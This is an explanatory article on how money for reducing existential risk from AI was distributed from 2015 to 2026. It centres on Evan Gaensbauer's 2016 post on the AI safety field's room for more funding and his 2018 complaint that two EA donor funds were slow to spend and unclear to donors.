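# Evan Gaensbauer on AI safety field-building and existential-risk funding

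## Who Evan Gaensbauer is and how existential-risk money was handed out

Evan Gaensbauer is a long-time organizer in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good per unit of money or time. Gaensbauer writes on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, the discussion site of the overlapping rationality community. Recurring subjects include who gets the money meant to reduce existential risk, who goes without it, and what people working on AI safety should do.

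Gaensbauer organized in local groups and online for about a decade, until around 2023. The work produced practical posts, including a list of remote volunteering opportunities, a public spreadsheet of resources sorted by career type and an announcement of a careers advising network. In a comment apparently from late 2024, Gaensbauer wrote of having stopped organizing the year before, no longer confident about helping the movement grow, but still taking part in it. The same forum profile shows 866 comments.

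Gaensbauer (2022), in *Evan_Gaensbauer's Quick takes*, a running thread of short notes, disclosed past interests on 16 January 2023. The two that involved money, both in 2018, were an EA Grant from a small-grants program run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and a contract of a couple of months as a part-time researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, whose successor is the Center on Long-Term Risk. Gaensbauer also mentioned having friends at EA organizations and spending a few months as a nominal board member of a small one, now defunct, and concluded that no conflict of interest remained. That seems right for formal conflicts in 2023. The EA Grant is still relevant because Gaensbauer's 2018 complaint about how two donor funds treated small projects involves the same program.

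### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and pandemics are candidates, but much of the money discussed here went to risk from artificial intelligence. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing great harm. The charity evaluator GiveWell's overview *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gave two examples of such harm. Someone could use the technology as a weapon or a tool of social control, or someone could build a very powerful agent whose values do not match humanity's. The second could happen without malice, because an agent that pursues a badly specified goal hard enough may take resources that people need to live.

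AI safety field-building means growing the field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people, as opposed to doing research such as studying how machines might learn human preferences. Running a summer school for students is one example of field-building. The field was still small in 2015. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did almost all the AI safety work of 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organizations had some program in the area. These figures are rough because they leave out computer scientists who did relevant work without calling it AI safety, and they rely on a guess that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year.

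Room for more funding is the most extra money an organization or field could put to good use in a given period. Gaensbauer noted in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016) that the period is usually the next fiscal year and that people mostly used the phrase about single charities. Room for more funding matters to donors because of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without their gift. If another funder would have filled the gap anyway, the gift mainly saves that funder money.

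### The routes the money took

One of the largest donors was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, advised the foundation. Program officers investigated possible grantees and recommended grants, which were often large. *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* reports a grant of over $5 million to set up a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)* (2018) records a grant of £2 million to CEA in June 2018. When Open Philanthropy explained a grant to MIRI, it called the institute a relatively "shovel-ready" opportunity with room for more funding. This route suited groups of that kind, which already had staff, a record and a plan for spending more.

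*EA Funds beta launch* (Vaughan, 2017) describes two limits on Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy tried to cap its share of any one organization's budget so that grantees would not depend on a single funder. Very small or urgent grants could also be impractical because they had to go through Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy.

In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, Elon Musk made a single gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, to distribute as research grants. Most of it was for technical work, with the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER 2015). The institute received about 300 proposals requesting about $100 million in total. In March, its *AI grant results* (2015) reported that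 reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full versions.

The 37 winning teams shared about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists an award of $1.5 million for a strategy research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A little went to field-building, with $111,757 for the Center for Applied Rationality to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers and $88,050 for a summer program. The institute held back the remaining $4 million for later, and a second round followed in 2018.

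The institute had planned to give $6 million, and Open Philanthropy provided the rest of the $7 million. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. Part of the problem was a condition on Musk's gift that required the institute to pay out the $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so every one-year or two-year project it accepted left money unspent in the later years. Open Philanthropy persuaded a number of applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period and used its own money to cover shorter projects.

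The 2015 round was probably less friendly to newcomers than it looks, although individuals and small teams could apply. Applicants needed a research proposal by a fixed date, and a host institution's overhead could not exceed 15%. The Future of Life Institute advised finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this advice and the long forms made applying less worthwhile and may have deterred some strong proposals from leading institutions. The program suited academics who had a research idea and a university to hold the money. The institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* was explicitly for researchers at academic and other nonprofit institutions.

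In a pooled fund, many people put in money and one manager chooses the grants. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, already ran one, the EA Giving Group, which had a $5,000 minimum for direct donors. In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) opened EA Funds, which had no minimum. In *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), CEA hoped that small donors acting together could work like "a people's foundation". Beckstead managed two of the four funds: the Long-Term Future Fund, for reducing existential risk (in practice mostly risk from AI), and the EA Community Fund, for building the EA movement.

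In the launch post, Vaughan proposed using the funds for work that Open Philanthropy did badly. They could back unusual, risky, urgent or very small projects, with some distance from Open Philanthropy's name, and give more to groups that had reached its funding cap. In principle, this suited the funds to new projects, but all the managers worked at Open Philanthropy or GiveWell. Vaughan acknowledged that this meant fewer points of view, more caution about reputation and less time to investigate each dollar. The sums were also modest at first. *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, a 2017 progress note, reported donations so far of $118,342 to the Long-Term Future Fund and $74,704 to the EA Community Fund. Both funds grew considerably but spent slowly, which Gaensbauer complained about in 2018.

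Individuals could apply to two schemes. EA Grants, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), aimed to relieve funding constraints on promising projects. In its first round it allocated £369,924 of a £500,000 budget (CEA, *Effective Altruism Grants project update*). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) mainly gave researchers administrative and logistical help (BERI, *BERI Grant Proposal 2017*, 2017), but it also had a grants program, to which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million in December 2017 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). Some of BERI's grants went to organizations. Its "Project Grants" were for individuals whose work bore directly on its mission and who needed less oversight than an ordinary contractor (BERI, announcement of the first round). From 2018, organizers of local EA groups could also get grants of $5,000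 to $100,000 from CEA (CEA, 2018).

Donors could also give directly to organizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a public fundraiser every year, and in 2016 it paired the appeal with a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 09/2018* (2018) reported that its Canadian donation service had handled a gift of C$1.33 million to MIRI, the largest MIRI had ever received from an individual. Donors who give directly have to judge the work themselves and guess what other funders will do. Direct giving also favors organizations that donors have already heard of.

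These routes overlapped. Open Philanthropy topped up the Musk grants, and its staff ran the pooled funds. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, July 2018* (2018) reports that Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to CEA also helped pay for EA Grants, and that Beckstead, who investigated that grant, was a trustee of CEA. BERI had applied to Open Philanthropy too. So a small group of people, many of whom knew one another, made a large share of the decisions. This could prevent duplication, but when one funder lacked the time to consider an applicant, the next might be relying on the same people's time.

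### The two-person project

Suppose two people were looking for $60,000 in the late spring of 2018 to run AI safety workshops for a year. Open Philanthropy's process was heavy for a sum of that size. The Future of Life Institute was funding research through institutions, and they were neither doing research nor affiliated with an institution. Beckstead had announced in April that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for new, small projects, which ruled out the Long-Term Future Fund, though it otherwise seemed a good fit. He gave the example of one or two people working for one or two years. Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, reproduced the announcement in full.

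Beckstead sent such applicants to EA Grants. When Gaensbauer looked at the EA Grants website that July, the program was not taking applications and the site gave no date for the next round. It reopened on 17 September with a deadline of 14 October, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018). Until then, the pair could apply to BERI, which had issued a request for proposals in June, if their workshops bore directly on existential risk and they could work with little supervision. They could also ask private donors if they knew any.

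Beckstead's reasons were serious. He worried less about wasted money than about a weak project damaging the reputation of important ideas, or continuing after it had failed and keeping a better one from taking its place. These risks justify vetting newcomers carefully, which may well take as many hours for a $60,000 project as for a $2 million grant to a familiar organization. If so, a grantmaker who wants to do the most good per hour will favor the familiar organization, even without any prejudice against small projects.

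It is hard to know how many projects this stopped, since funders tended to publish their grants but not their refusals. The gap was partly one of timing, because a pair who could wait until September had somewhere to apply. But there were few other places to try. *Closing the LTFF*, the later notice that the Long-Term Future Fund was shutting down, says that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017. Several high-volume grant programs have appeared since.

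### Gaensbauer's writing on the subject

Gaensbauer never set these views out as a system. Most of the evidence for them is forum posts and comments, many of them brief and some written as drafts for longer pieces that may not have followed. The main ones, by date:

- 12 May 2016: *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, on how much money the field could use.
- 23 July 2018: *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, on Beckstead's two funds.
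- 2019: a long comment by Gaensbauer on a $923,150 round of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, by then under new management.
- 29 December 2021: *Increased Availability and Willingness for Deployment of Resources for Effective Altruism and Long-Termism*.
- January 2023: several quick takes by Gaensbauer on whistleblowers, board seats and who, if anyone, governs EA.
- 22 August 2023: *Public Cognitive Dissonance About Existential Risk Is Terrifying*.
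- 13 April 2025: a quick take by Gaensbauer on Moskovitz's departure from the EA Forum and what it might mean for Good Ventures' grants.

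## The 2016 post on how much money AI safety could use

Gaensbauer published the post on 12 May 2016, when some donors were wondering whether AI safety still needed their money after Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Gaensbauer answered that the field could have used somewhere between $10 million and $25 million that year, but that people outside it had no reasonable way to estimate the figure.

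### The argument

The post started from a note by Topher Hallquist explaining his 2015 donations. Hallquist thought Musk's money had made it harder to find room for more funding, and saw a strong case for waiting to see what came of it. Gaensbauer had also heard people speculate about how much money the whole field could use, and thought the question made little sense until someone had worked out what the field was. Even if MIRI had enough cash for another year and the Future of Life Institute had made only a limited number of grants, that would not mean the field had all the money it could use.

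The post then goes through the organizations. MIRI had raised about $1 million a year and was planning a budget of $1,825,000, but its director, Nate Soares, had described how it could have spent up to $6 million in 2015. The Future of Life Institute had granted $6 million and had $5 million left to grant. Gaensbauer wrote that it could easily have granted more than twice as much. At the Future of Humanity Institute and two centres at Cambridge, most funding was for research only, so operations depended more on private donors. Nick Bostrom's new strategy centre, with its $1.5 million award, seemed to have enough for at least the rest of 2016.

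Gaensbauer based the estimate for the whole field on the organizations on a 2015 map by Andrew Critch, plus a few closely related ones. The post doesn't show how the listed amounts add up to $10 million to $25 million, and those amounts overlap, since Bostrom's centre relied on Future of Life Institute money and so, in small part, did MIRI. According to *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015), MIRI expected such grants to cover about $100,000 of its 2016 budget. Gaensbauer called the range conservative because the map left out much research and the listed groups could probably find more uses for money. Yet Gaensbauer later treated $25 million as a probable ceiling, and also put the answer "within an order of magnitude of $10 million", which taken literally means anything from $1 million to $100 million. The estimate is an educated guess, and Gaensbauer presented it as little more than that.

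Some people had suggested that the right level of funding for AI safety was around a trillion dollars. Gaensbauer thought this was absurd, at least until somebody had a roadmap for increasing funding from roughly $10 million a year to $100 million or $1 billion. The amount matters because an almost unlimited need for money would imply that everyone who is not an AI researcher should "earn to give", meaning take a well-paid job to donate.

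Gaensbauer also predicted that available money would grow, perhaps to more than $100 million worldwide in 2017 or 2018, but thought this could just as easily not happen. Projects needing money would probably grow more slowly, because organizations decide how fast to expand partly based on the funding they expect in later years. The EA Forum copy breaks off in the middle of this point, but the LessWrong copy continues with some reasons projects might grow faster. Gaensbauer expected growing concern about AI to attract researchers, the promise of money to attract more, and institutions such as MIRI to plan for faster expansion in response.

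The post warns donors about two mistakes but doesn't recommend a charity or an amount to give. A talented computer scientist might choose to earn money for a field that needed their research more. Or a small but critical organization might lose its donors because too many people had concluded that AI safety was already well funded.

### The replies

In the only reply on the EA Forum, a commenter challenged the claim that the Future of Life Institute could have granted twice as much. The commenter reasoned that Open Philanthropy had topped up the 2015 round by about $1 million and would have given more if it had seen more grants worth making.

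Open Philanthropy's own account mostly supports the commenter. The top-up was enough to cover every proposal the review panel had judged to be among the strongest. Open Philanthropy's staff, who reviewed the first round with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor, also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's poll of reviewers had led them to expect. None of this suggests that another $11 million could have been spent equally well in that round. But the top-up is only evidence of how much money one research competition could use well under its own rules, some of which discouraged applicants. It is not evidence about operations staff at Oxford or people who never applied.

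On LessWrong, a commenter named Turchin worried that AI safety could get too much money. Turchin argued that if a field with 100 trained researchers hires 1,000 people, the trained ones get lost in the crowd, and good papers go unread because nobody has time to read every paper. Someone replied that an institution such as MIRI might need to expand faster than the rest of the field to evaluate all the papers. Turchin also feared that rival theories of how to make AI friendly to people could lead to wars between AI systems. Another commenter strongly disagreed and thought a single theory would be more dangerous, because it would probably be misguided and people might notice too late.

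Most of the thread was about AI wars, but the point about dilution is more relevant to funding. Turchin's numbers were only illustrative. Still, room for more funding means how much money a field can put to *good* use, and a field can spend a large sum long before it has enough experienced people to spend it well.

### Why a field is harder to measure than a charity

Donors can at least ask a single charity how much more money it could use. For its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI published a basic target of $750,000, a growth target of $1 million and a stretch target of $1.25 million, and said that donations beyond the stretch target would probably not change its 2017 plans much. This is close to a standard statement of room for more funding. But the answer depends on which plans the charity counts, since a year earlier Soares had described uses for as much as $6 million.

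Asking organizations how much money they could use leaves out the work people could do if the right organization existed. Owen Cotton-Barratt ran into this problem when choosing his own donation for 2016. He wanted more people to work on the research agenda of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but wrote in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* that he knew of no way to fund that directly. Some researchers can work alone, but *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that almost nobody with a family or an established career will take that risk, and that many people prefer to work in an organization.

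Suppose a field has five groups that could together use $10 million next year, and there are good ideas for 30 more groups, each able to use $1 million once it is running. Adding up existing budgets gives $10 million, and counting every good idea gives $40 million. But if only four of the 30 ideas have a person ready to lead them, the field can use $14 million next year, and a donor who offers $40 million will have to hold most of it back or spend it badly. All three figures are correct answers to slightly different questions. Gaensbauer's range came mostly from adding up existing budgets, which is a good reason to think it was low as an estimate of what the field might eventually use. It is a much weaker reason to think the field could have used more in 2016.

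Hiring also limits how much existing groups can spend. MIRI expected to come in slightly under its $1,825,000 budget for 2016 because it had taken on fewer new researchers than planned. AI Impacts warned that slow hiring at new university centres could hold down the field's spending in 2017. It also noted that spending can be a misleading measure, because several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more. These moves raised the field's spending without a matching rise in work done.

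The amount a field can use also depends on how much money people expect to be available. A researcher is more likely to leave a university job to start a group if funding looks likely to last five years, and the new group then needs that money. Gaensbauer makes this point in the passage about expectations, and it may be the most useful idea in the post. A field's room for more funding partly depends on what funders promise, so they can't measure it before making any commitments.

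### Money or talent in 2016

MIRI's fundraiser that autumn was a partial test of the post. It ran from 16 September to 31 October, and MIRI (2016) reported that 251 donors gave $589,248, about $160,000 short of the basic target. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) attributed the shortfall mainly to donors waiting until the end of the year. The shortfall left MIRI with more candidates for three-month trials than it could afford to take on. MIRI estimated that an extra $75,000 a year would probably pay for one more trial over the next 18 months, up to a maximum of three to five trials, so it could have used more money, but not a great deal more.

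Late donations closed the funding gap by 22 December, though MIRI said it was still limited in how many researchers it could try out. A year later it had passed its third and final target, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), and it also received $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy.

Cotton-Barratt chose to donate to MIRI on 30 November 2016. He thought newer work in AI safety, such as the Berkeley center and the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, was limited more by talent and capacity than by money. Part of his case for MIRI was that it had a pipeline of recruits and had just missed its fundraising target, so a donation there was more likely to change how much work got done. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* he estimated that this gave MIRI an advantage of perhaps 5 to 20 times over other technical safety work for someone allocating money, compared with someone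 allocating labor, but he was "pretty uncertain about this number". He did not fully endorse MIRI's research.

This fits Gaensbauer's warning against treating the field as one thing, since one part of it lacked money while another lacked people. It fits the dollar range less well, because if the newer groups could not hire fast enough, the field could not have used much of the estimated $10 million to $25 million. AI Impacts counted $6.6 million in spending for 2016, which is below the range but doesn't settle whether the range was right, since Gaensbauer was estimating what the field could have spent, not what it did spend. AI Impacts forecast $10.5 million for 2017, so by its count the possible jump to $100 million was not close to happening that year.

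### Money or talent in 2026

The balance has shifted more than once since. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency fortune, offered the field a great deal of new money, and some people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organizations. The money was gone within months, and the new organizations had to compete for what was left. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, someone from the research group FAR urged organizations to cut costs because spending that made sense when funding was plentiful might no longer be justified. In 2016, when organizations could not tell what they would receive in later years, Gaensbauer thought they were smart to guard against this kind of trouble.

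By February 2026 the prevailing view was again that people were scarcer than money. The Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The conclusion that talent was the constraint came from themes in memos attendees wrote for the event, not from a direct survey question. Critics objected that the invitations favored people who already thought alike. Established leaders are also probably not the people who struggle most to get a first grant. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top among the kinds of work attendees thought most needed significantly more resources, while only 15% picked technical safety research.

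Grantmakers are one scarce kind of talent. Open Philanthropy roughly tripled its technical AI safety team over about a year, and the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works there, judged that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If he is right, there were already good projects and money to fund them in 2024, but too few staff to match the two. Applicants waiting for grants would have experienced this shortage of talent as a shortage of money.

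Far more money may be coming. Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei now runs, went public on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) relays an estimate that Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion in shares at $95 a share. The seven cofounders have also promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but that promise is not legally binding. These sums depend on the share price, which had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

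Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) found nonprofits hoping for a share for causes from global health to animal welfare. If 1% of the employee pledges and matches went to AI safety, that would be $760 million at $95 a share, more than five times the technical grants Open Philanthropy made in 2025. Gaensbauer's old demand for a roadmap from $10 million to $1 billion a year now looks practically relevant.

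Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes notes a further possible delay: a donor-advised fund doesn't have to pay out anything in a given year, so shares given to one could sit there for some time before a charity can use the money. A project that needs $60,000 this winter cannot hire with money that has only been pledged. If the new money arrives, a smaller donor's gift will probably do more beforehand than afterward, particularly at a group too small or too new for the large funders to have looked at yet.

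## The 2018 complaint about two funds that were slow to spend

On 23 July 2018 Gaensbauer complained on the EA Forum that Nick Beckstead's two donor funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund, had left a great deal of money unspent and told donors very little about it. Each fund had made one grant in almost a year and a half, with about $14,000 going to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and about $83,000 to EA Sweden. Gaensbauer put the unspent money at over $1 million in the Long-Term Future Fund and almost $600,000 in the EA Community Fund.

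### The complaint

Henry Stanley had posted about the funds in January and April. Gaensbauer had emailed CEA, and someone there replied in April that CEA expected to publish plans for more grants and more openness before July. Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds at CEA, had promised details within a couple of weeks. By 22 July, neither the plans nor the details had appeared.

The managers of the other two funds also had demanding jobs, but they had been spending. In April, Elie Hassenfeld paid $1.5 million to a charity that treats parasitic worms, and Lewis Bollard paid $750,000 to animal welfare groups in March and April.

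Gaensbauer's more serious charge was that CEA had given donors a false impression of what the funds would support. On the web pages for both funds, CEA said that people might not want to donate if they preferred established organizations to new or small projects without a funding record, because the manager had often funded newer groups and this was "likely to continue". Yet in April Beckstead had written that he would mostly support organizations he knew and had funded before, and that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects. Gaensbauer thought donors would very likely have given to new projects if the funds had not existed.

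Gaensbauer recommended that Beckstead or CEA's executives publish a new plan for the two funds, that CEA consider hiring more managers, and that donors tell CEA what kinds of projects they wanted to support. He also recommended that people stop donating to either fund until at least one of these things happened.

Beckstead's April update, which the post reproduces, promised to use up all the money by 1 July 2018 and was vague only about grants in 2019. Gaensbauer wrongly inferred from this vagueness that most of the money would sit for almost two years. He could have made the simpler complaint that the July deadline had passed three weeks before the post and nobody had announced any grants.

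### How much money there was and what the delay cost

The post gives two sets of balances for April: the $1 million and $600,000 above, and a smaller pair, $348,167 and $206,271. The smaller pair exactly matches the balances in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, which Stanley posted at the end of January. Those balances were therefore about two months out of date by April, and much of the growth that alarmed Gaensbauer probably happened over the winter. Beckstead mentioned an influx of cryptocurrency donations.

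The larger balances were overstated. CEA explained that its March figures included money it was expecting but had not received, some of it large test donations that people had entered on the website and never paid. Beckstead emptied the funds that summer, paying out $917,000 and $526,000. The correction hardly weakens the complaint, because these sums are still many times larger than the two grants made before then.

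Stanley had cited a survey in which EA organizations valued a donation a year away at 12% less than the same donation now. At that rate, holding $917,000 for a year costs about $110,000. But most of the money had not been there that long. If $348,167 was in the fund by the end of January, about $569,000 came later. If the older money waited a year on average and the newer money five months, the cost is roughly $42,000 plus $28,000, or $70,000.

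Even the 12% is doubtful. An organization with plenty of cash loses little by waiting, and Beckstead thought the groups he was about to fund were much less short of money than they used to be. A new project that can't start without a grant may lose a founder to another job, a far bigger loss than 12%. So the harm from the delay depends a lot on who should have had the money.

### Beckstead's replies

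Beckstead answered the same day. He had just recommended grants that would use up both funds. He had made few grants before then because Open Philanthropy, which had more money, could pay for most of what he wanted to support, so he had concentrated on his work there. He hoped EA Grants and BERI would fund new projects. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if someone suitable could do it, and wrote that this was "under consideration right now".

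On 2 August he replied about the web pages, saying that he had never meant the funds to focus on emerging organizations and that the main description of the Long-Term Future Fund didn't say they would. The sentence Gaensbauer relied on was a warning to cautious donors that he *might* fund newer groups. He regretted the wording and thought "may" would have been more accurate than "likely". Since the launch he had also found fewer new groups he wanted to prioritize than he had expected.

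I find the wording dispute closer than either side made it sound.

BERI and EA Sweden were both emerging organizations, so Beckstead had not ignored such groups. But CEA had proposed in its launch post that the funds be used for small, risky and unusual projects that Open Philanthropy handled badly, so donors were relying on more than one badly worded sentence. Gaensbauer's claim that CEA had promised plenty of room for more funding was weaker, because the same pages included a warning that good, neglected opportunities had become harder to find since Open Philanthropy entered these areas.

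Beckstead had turned away small projects because he had no time to vet them and feared that weak ones could do harm. One commenter replied that someone without time to evaluate projects should not be running the fund, and that CEA could pay others to do it. The commenter also saw hubris in the idea that a small new organization might do net harm.

The worry about harm is reasonable. In a small field, a bad series of workshops could put off the few researchers who attend, and a better organizer may not bother to start a rival series. But then someone with enough time has to do the vetting, and EA Grants, which Beckstead was relying on for this, was closed that July.

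### Where the money went

The grants went to five organizations, all of them well known within EA. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) gives the amounts:

| Organization | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Community Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $488,994 | – |
| Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to pledge to charity | – | $393,939 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | $162,537 | $56,061 |
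| Center for Applied Rationality | $174,021 | – |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice | $91,450 | $75,818 |

Beckstead suggested that the recipients spend the money on saving staff time, for example through better electronics or help with childcare, though they were free to use it for something else. He set the amounts roughly by number of staff, with extra for MIRI. He left out university groups because he thought their rules made this kind of spending difficult.

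An anonymous commenter wondered whether the short explanation was "a joke or a calculated insult to the EA community". Another thought it very unlikely that groups which were not short of money would make better use of extra funding than a new organization would. One monthly donor had decided to cancel even before the announcement, after reading Gaensbauer's post. But a former CEA employee who gave to both funds was grateful to leave the choice to Beckstead, whose full-time job was working out which organizations would do the most good.

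Gaensbauer was kinder in his replies than in the post. He wrote that Beckstead's explanations "more than exonerate" him from accusations of bad faith, and apologized for the accusations the post had attracted. He now blamed CEA for failing to keep donors informed. He also defended the staff benefits, arguing that people at EA organizations had given up other opportunities to work there, had ordinary needs, and should not have to live as ascetics. He called whether new projects should have received the money instead "another question entirely".

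On 4 August Gaensbauer made a larger concession, saying that donors would probably have given to much the same charities without the funds, so time and trust had been wasted but not money. This contradicts the post's claim that donors would very likely have supported new projects. Gaensbauer had no data for either view, but the later one is more believable, because someone who gives to a fund to save time is unlikely to go looking for two-person projects.

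### Did the funds duplicate Open Philanthropy?

Another commenter doubted that the two funds were needed. Beckstead already handled larger Open Philanthropy grants in the same areas, including $3.75 million to MIRI, and Open Philanthropy had been spending less than its budget. Donors might therefore be putting money "on the wrong side of a bottleneck", where it would sit until Beckstead had time to allocate it, without increasing what charities received.

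Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) names Beckstead as the investigator for its grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million a year for three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In 2016 it had given only $500,000, with strong reservations about MIRI's research. It increased its support largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of the research overall, but was more confident that it had some chance of being extremely valuable.

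Less than a year later, the Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI another $488,994. In CEA's *EA Funds* (2018), an update from that August, Beckstead explained that he chose these recipients in large part because he had wanted to make larger grants through Open Philanthropy but had not been able to. So the grant probably added to MIRI's funding rather than simply replacing Open Philanthropy's money. But Beckstead was again choosing a group he had already funded, and a donor who agreed with him could have given to MIRI directly, months earlier.

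Jeff Kaufman pointed out that Bollard also ran a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. Another commenter guessed that Bollard often had further grants he wanted to make, while Beckstead could usually persuade Open Philanthropy to pay for his. If so, the problem was more that Beckstead had little use for his two funds than that Open Philanthropy staff ran the funds.

### More managers

Gaensbauer's main proposal was to appoint more managers. A commenter who had suggested several funds, each with its own manager, listed some possible drawbacks, including tension between managers and a greater chance that someone would fund a harmful project. Gaensbauer replied that managers might equally cover one another's blind spots, and said he was "confused" by the worry about harmful projects.

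That worry makes sense if each manager can act alone. Suppose five managers each have a 10% chance of mistakenly approving a particular bad project. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If three of the five have to agree, the chance is below 1%. Real managers talk to each other and share some mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller. A committee can also turn down a strange but excellent project that one enthusiast would have funded, which hurts emerging organizations.

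CEA preferred committees, and it had started looking for new managers before Gaensbauer complained. According to CEA, Beckstead said in April that he was interested in stepping down, and the search began in late May. CEA had set aside active work on EA Funds early in the year and decided in mid-June to resume it. It regretted not telling people.

CEA also conceded part of the complaint. It had assumed that managers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell would easily find good grants that their employers were reluctant to make, but this had not always been true. It now thought that well-connected donors could plausibly do better than the funds, for example by backing an early project they knew about. It added each fund's current balance to the website.

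CEA announced the new management teams on 27 October 2018, with a commitment to regular grants. In December 2021 Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at CEA when the post came out, praised it as a fair way to hold powerful people accountable and thought the problem "would have taken much longer to address otherwise". Vaughan was well placed to judge, but CEA's dates suggest that Beckstead would have been replaced anyway. The post probably did more to speed up the explanations, which came within weeks of it, after months of missed promises.

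### The Long-Term Future Fund after Beckstead

The new team's first round was small. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists $95,500 in grants, including $21,000 for an AI safety summer school and $20,000 for an online forecasting community. More than half still went to two established groups, MIRI and Ought. Over 50 smaller projects had applied, and the managers would have been interested in giving them about $250,000 in total, but they ran out of time to evaluate many of the promising ones.

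This supports Gaensbauer's belief that good small projects existed, and also Beckstead's point that vetting them takes time. But the $250,000 was only about a sixth of what Beckstead had just paid out from the two funds, which suggests that small projects of this kind could not have absorbed all that money in one round.

The fund soon made much larger rounds of grants. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reports $875,150 in grants, some to individuals and some to established groups such as MIRI. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report 18 grants worth $982,469 and write that people could now apply at any time. Transparency improved less steadily, as their report was substantially late and grantees could now choose not to appear in public reports. The overlap with Open Philanthropy also returned, and EA Funds later announced that the fund's chair, who had joined Open Philanthropy's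 staff, would step down to increase the separation.

By EA Funds' count, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million from 2017 to August 2026. The average grant was about $43,000. Beckstead would not have reviewed a two-person project's request for $60,000 in 2018, but such a request was later close to the fund's usual grant size.

### The 2026 closure

On 11 August 2026 the managers announced that they were closing the fund. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its lead, Caleb Parikh, said the managers had other work that seemed more valuable and that many more funders now supported AI safety. Some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies or policy work, also created legal or reputational risks for CEA. Over time he had narrowed what he was willing to consider.

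About $0.9 million of the remaining money was intended to start the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at CEA for early projects on risks from advanced AI. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, takes applications at any time and plans to publish quarterly reports. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. This design addresses Gaensbauer's 2018 complaint, but the fund has no track record yet. Giving What We Can considers it a new fund that cannot inherit the old one's recommendation, and expects to evaluate it in early 2027 (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026).

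The remaining $2.8 million or so was for existing applicants and other projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers. Evaluators rank projects, and funders choose whose rankings to follow and how much weight to give each. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if a funder giving $3 million and another giving $1 million both want to fund a $100,000 project, they pay $75,000 and $25,000. Funders therefore gain little by waiting for each other to pay, a common problem when donors make decisions separately.

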